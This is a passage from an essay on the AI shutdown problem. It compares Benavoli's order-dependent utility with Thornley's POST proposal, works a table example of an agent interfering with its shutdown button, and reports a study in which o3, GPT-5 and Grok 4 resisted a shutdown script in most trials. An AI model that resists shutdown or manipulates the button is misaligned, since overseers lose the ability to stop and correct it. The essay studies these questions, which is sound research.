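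The model also leaves out attempts to influence the order. A machine that obeys gets the same top score whether the human tells it to stop or to continue, so its preference between the two orders depends on its task. If it expects to achieve more by running for longer, it has a reason to prevent the human from ordering a shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they don't consider decisions over time, including sacrifices a machine might make now to be able to manipulate the button later. Their rule therefore makes a machine obey an order it has received, but doesn't meet Thornley's requirement that it not manipulate the button.

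### Removing the preference for a longer run

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) presents Thornley's first theorem, which concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone or change the chance that someone presses it. According to the theorem, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, works backwards from its later choices, and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. A second theorem states that an agent that makes fine enough distinctions to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

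Making the agent indifferent to shutdown doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it collects coins and is indifferent between any short run and any long run. It is then indifferent between a short run with one coin and a long run, and between that long run and a short run with two coins. By transitivity, it must be indifferent between one coin and two, so it has no reason to collect more coins.

Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers two coins to one when the runs are equally long, but has no preference between a short run and a long run. This differs from indifference because adding a coin to one of those runs doesn't make the agent prefer it. The proposal is called POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens in a run. Because the agent doesn't prefer a long run to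 a short one, the first theorem no longer shows that it has a reason to resist shutdown.

A set of reward functions can represent these preferences, though this construction is not Thornley's. The set contains a reward function for the task and every function that results from adding a constant to the reward of each run, where the constant depends only on the run's length. All the functions rank runs of equal length the same way, but for any two runs of different lengths, some functions rank the first higher and others rank the second higher.

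This set does not stop the agent from resisting. Suppose a short run is worth 1 for the task and a long run is worth 10, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button and cut the run short. The agent can reduce that chance to 10%, but the effort lowers the value of the run by 0.2 whether or not someone presses the button.

| Choice | Value of a short run | Value of a long run | Expected value for the task |
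|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Interfere with the button | 0.8 | 9.8 | 8.9 |

An agent with the original reward function interferes with the shutdown button. When the agent uses the whole set, interfering scores higher under some functions, but leaving the button alone scores higher under others because they add enough reward to short runs. E-admissibility and maximality therefore permit both actions, so the agent may still give up reward to avoid shutdown.

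Thornley's proposal also requires the agent to compare its options separately for each length of run, ignoring how likely each length is. Leaving the button alone is then better at both lengths, by 1 to 0.8 and by 10 to 9.8. An agent would also leave the button alone if that were its default and it changed course only when all its reward functions favored doing so. The gaps in the agent's preferences remove its reason to prefer a long run, but it leaves the button alone because of the added condition or the default.

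In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley, Alexander Roman and colleagues tried to train agents to behave this way in gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments made of squares. The reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, which encourages it to choose between lengths at random. They measured usefulness, which is how well the agent does its task at whatever length it chooses, and neutrality, which is how evenly it spreads its choices between lengths.

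Good scores on these measures don't show that an agent has the gaps Thornley wants. An agent that is indifferent between two runs may also choose between them at random. To tell indifference from a gap, researchers would have to improve one run slightly and see whether the agent starts to choose it every time.

### Objections to Thornley's proposal

Thorstad argues that proposals of this kind carry a high "safety tax", because they make agents less capable. This could happen under the rule of comparing runs length by length (the example is not Thorstad's). Suppose a delivery robot could spend a minute checking its battery to avoid breaking down halfway. If a breakdown counts as the end of a run, the check's only benefit is to make a long run more likely, which the robot ignores. At every run length, the check takes a minute the robot could have used for deliveries, so the robot skips it.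 To avoid this, its designers would need to distinguish shutdowns it should accept from breakdowns it should prevent.

Wentworth's earlier worry that such an agent might protect whatever plan it settled on at the start also applies. The agent also still needs a way to avoid making a series of trades that are each permitted but together guarantee a loss.

Thorstad also questions whether designers need a solution with such large drawbacks. He discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. An instruction to comply reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took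 priority over every other one reduced its rate to 2%.

Thorstad considers this weak evidence that future systems would resist when a catastrophe was at stake. The study used a single task in which nothing harmful could happen, and in a separate test of three leading models, the resistance disappeared once the instructions explained how to comply. This is a fair criticism of using the study to predict catastrophe. However, Benavoli and colleagues point out that most models in the study resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over what the user writes. Giving an instruction formal priority evidently doesn't ensure that a trained model will prioritize it.

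Thorstad suggests that an agent's preferences could depend on what people ask of it. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant it has found, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working but want to stop when asked. This proposal resembles Benavoli and colleagues' order-dependent utility and has the same problem, because a dog that obeys when told may still learn to eat things when nobody is watching.

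### Gaps in the human's preferences and in the machine's

Benavoli and Thornley both use incomplete preferences, but for different agents. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the human can't rank some options, and the robot tries to learn this. In Thornley's proposal, the machine has no preference between runs of different lengths, even if the people around it are quite certain that they want it to stop.

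A machine that copied a person's preferences might not have the gaps Thornley wants. Someone who can't choose between the seaside and the mountains may still want their booking assistant to keep running until it has booked something. If the assistant adopts that preference, it has a reason to avoid early shutdown, even though it has correctly learned that the person can't rank the destinations.

Thornley's preference gaps don't give a machine a reason to ask what people want. The assistant might have no preference about how long it runs and be unsure whether its user prefers the seaside. It could book the wrong holiday without asking, and let the user switch it off afterwards.
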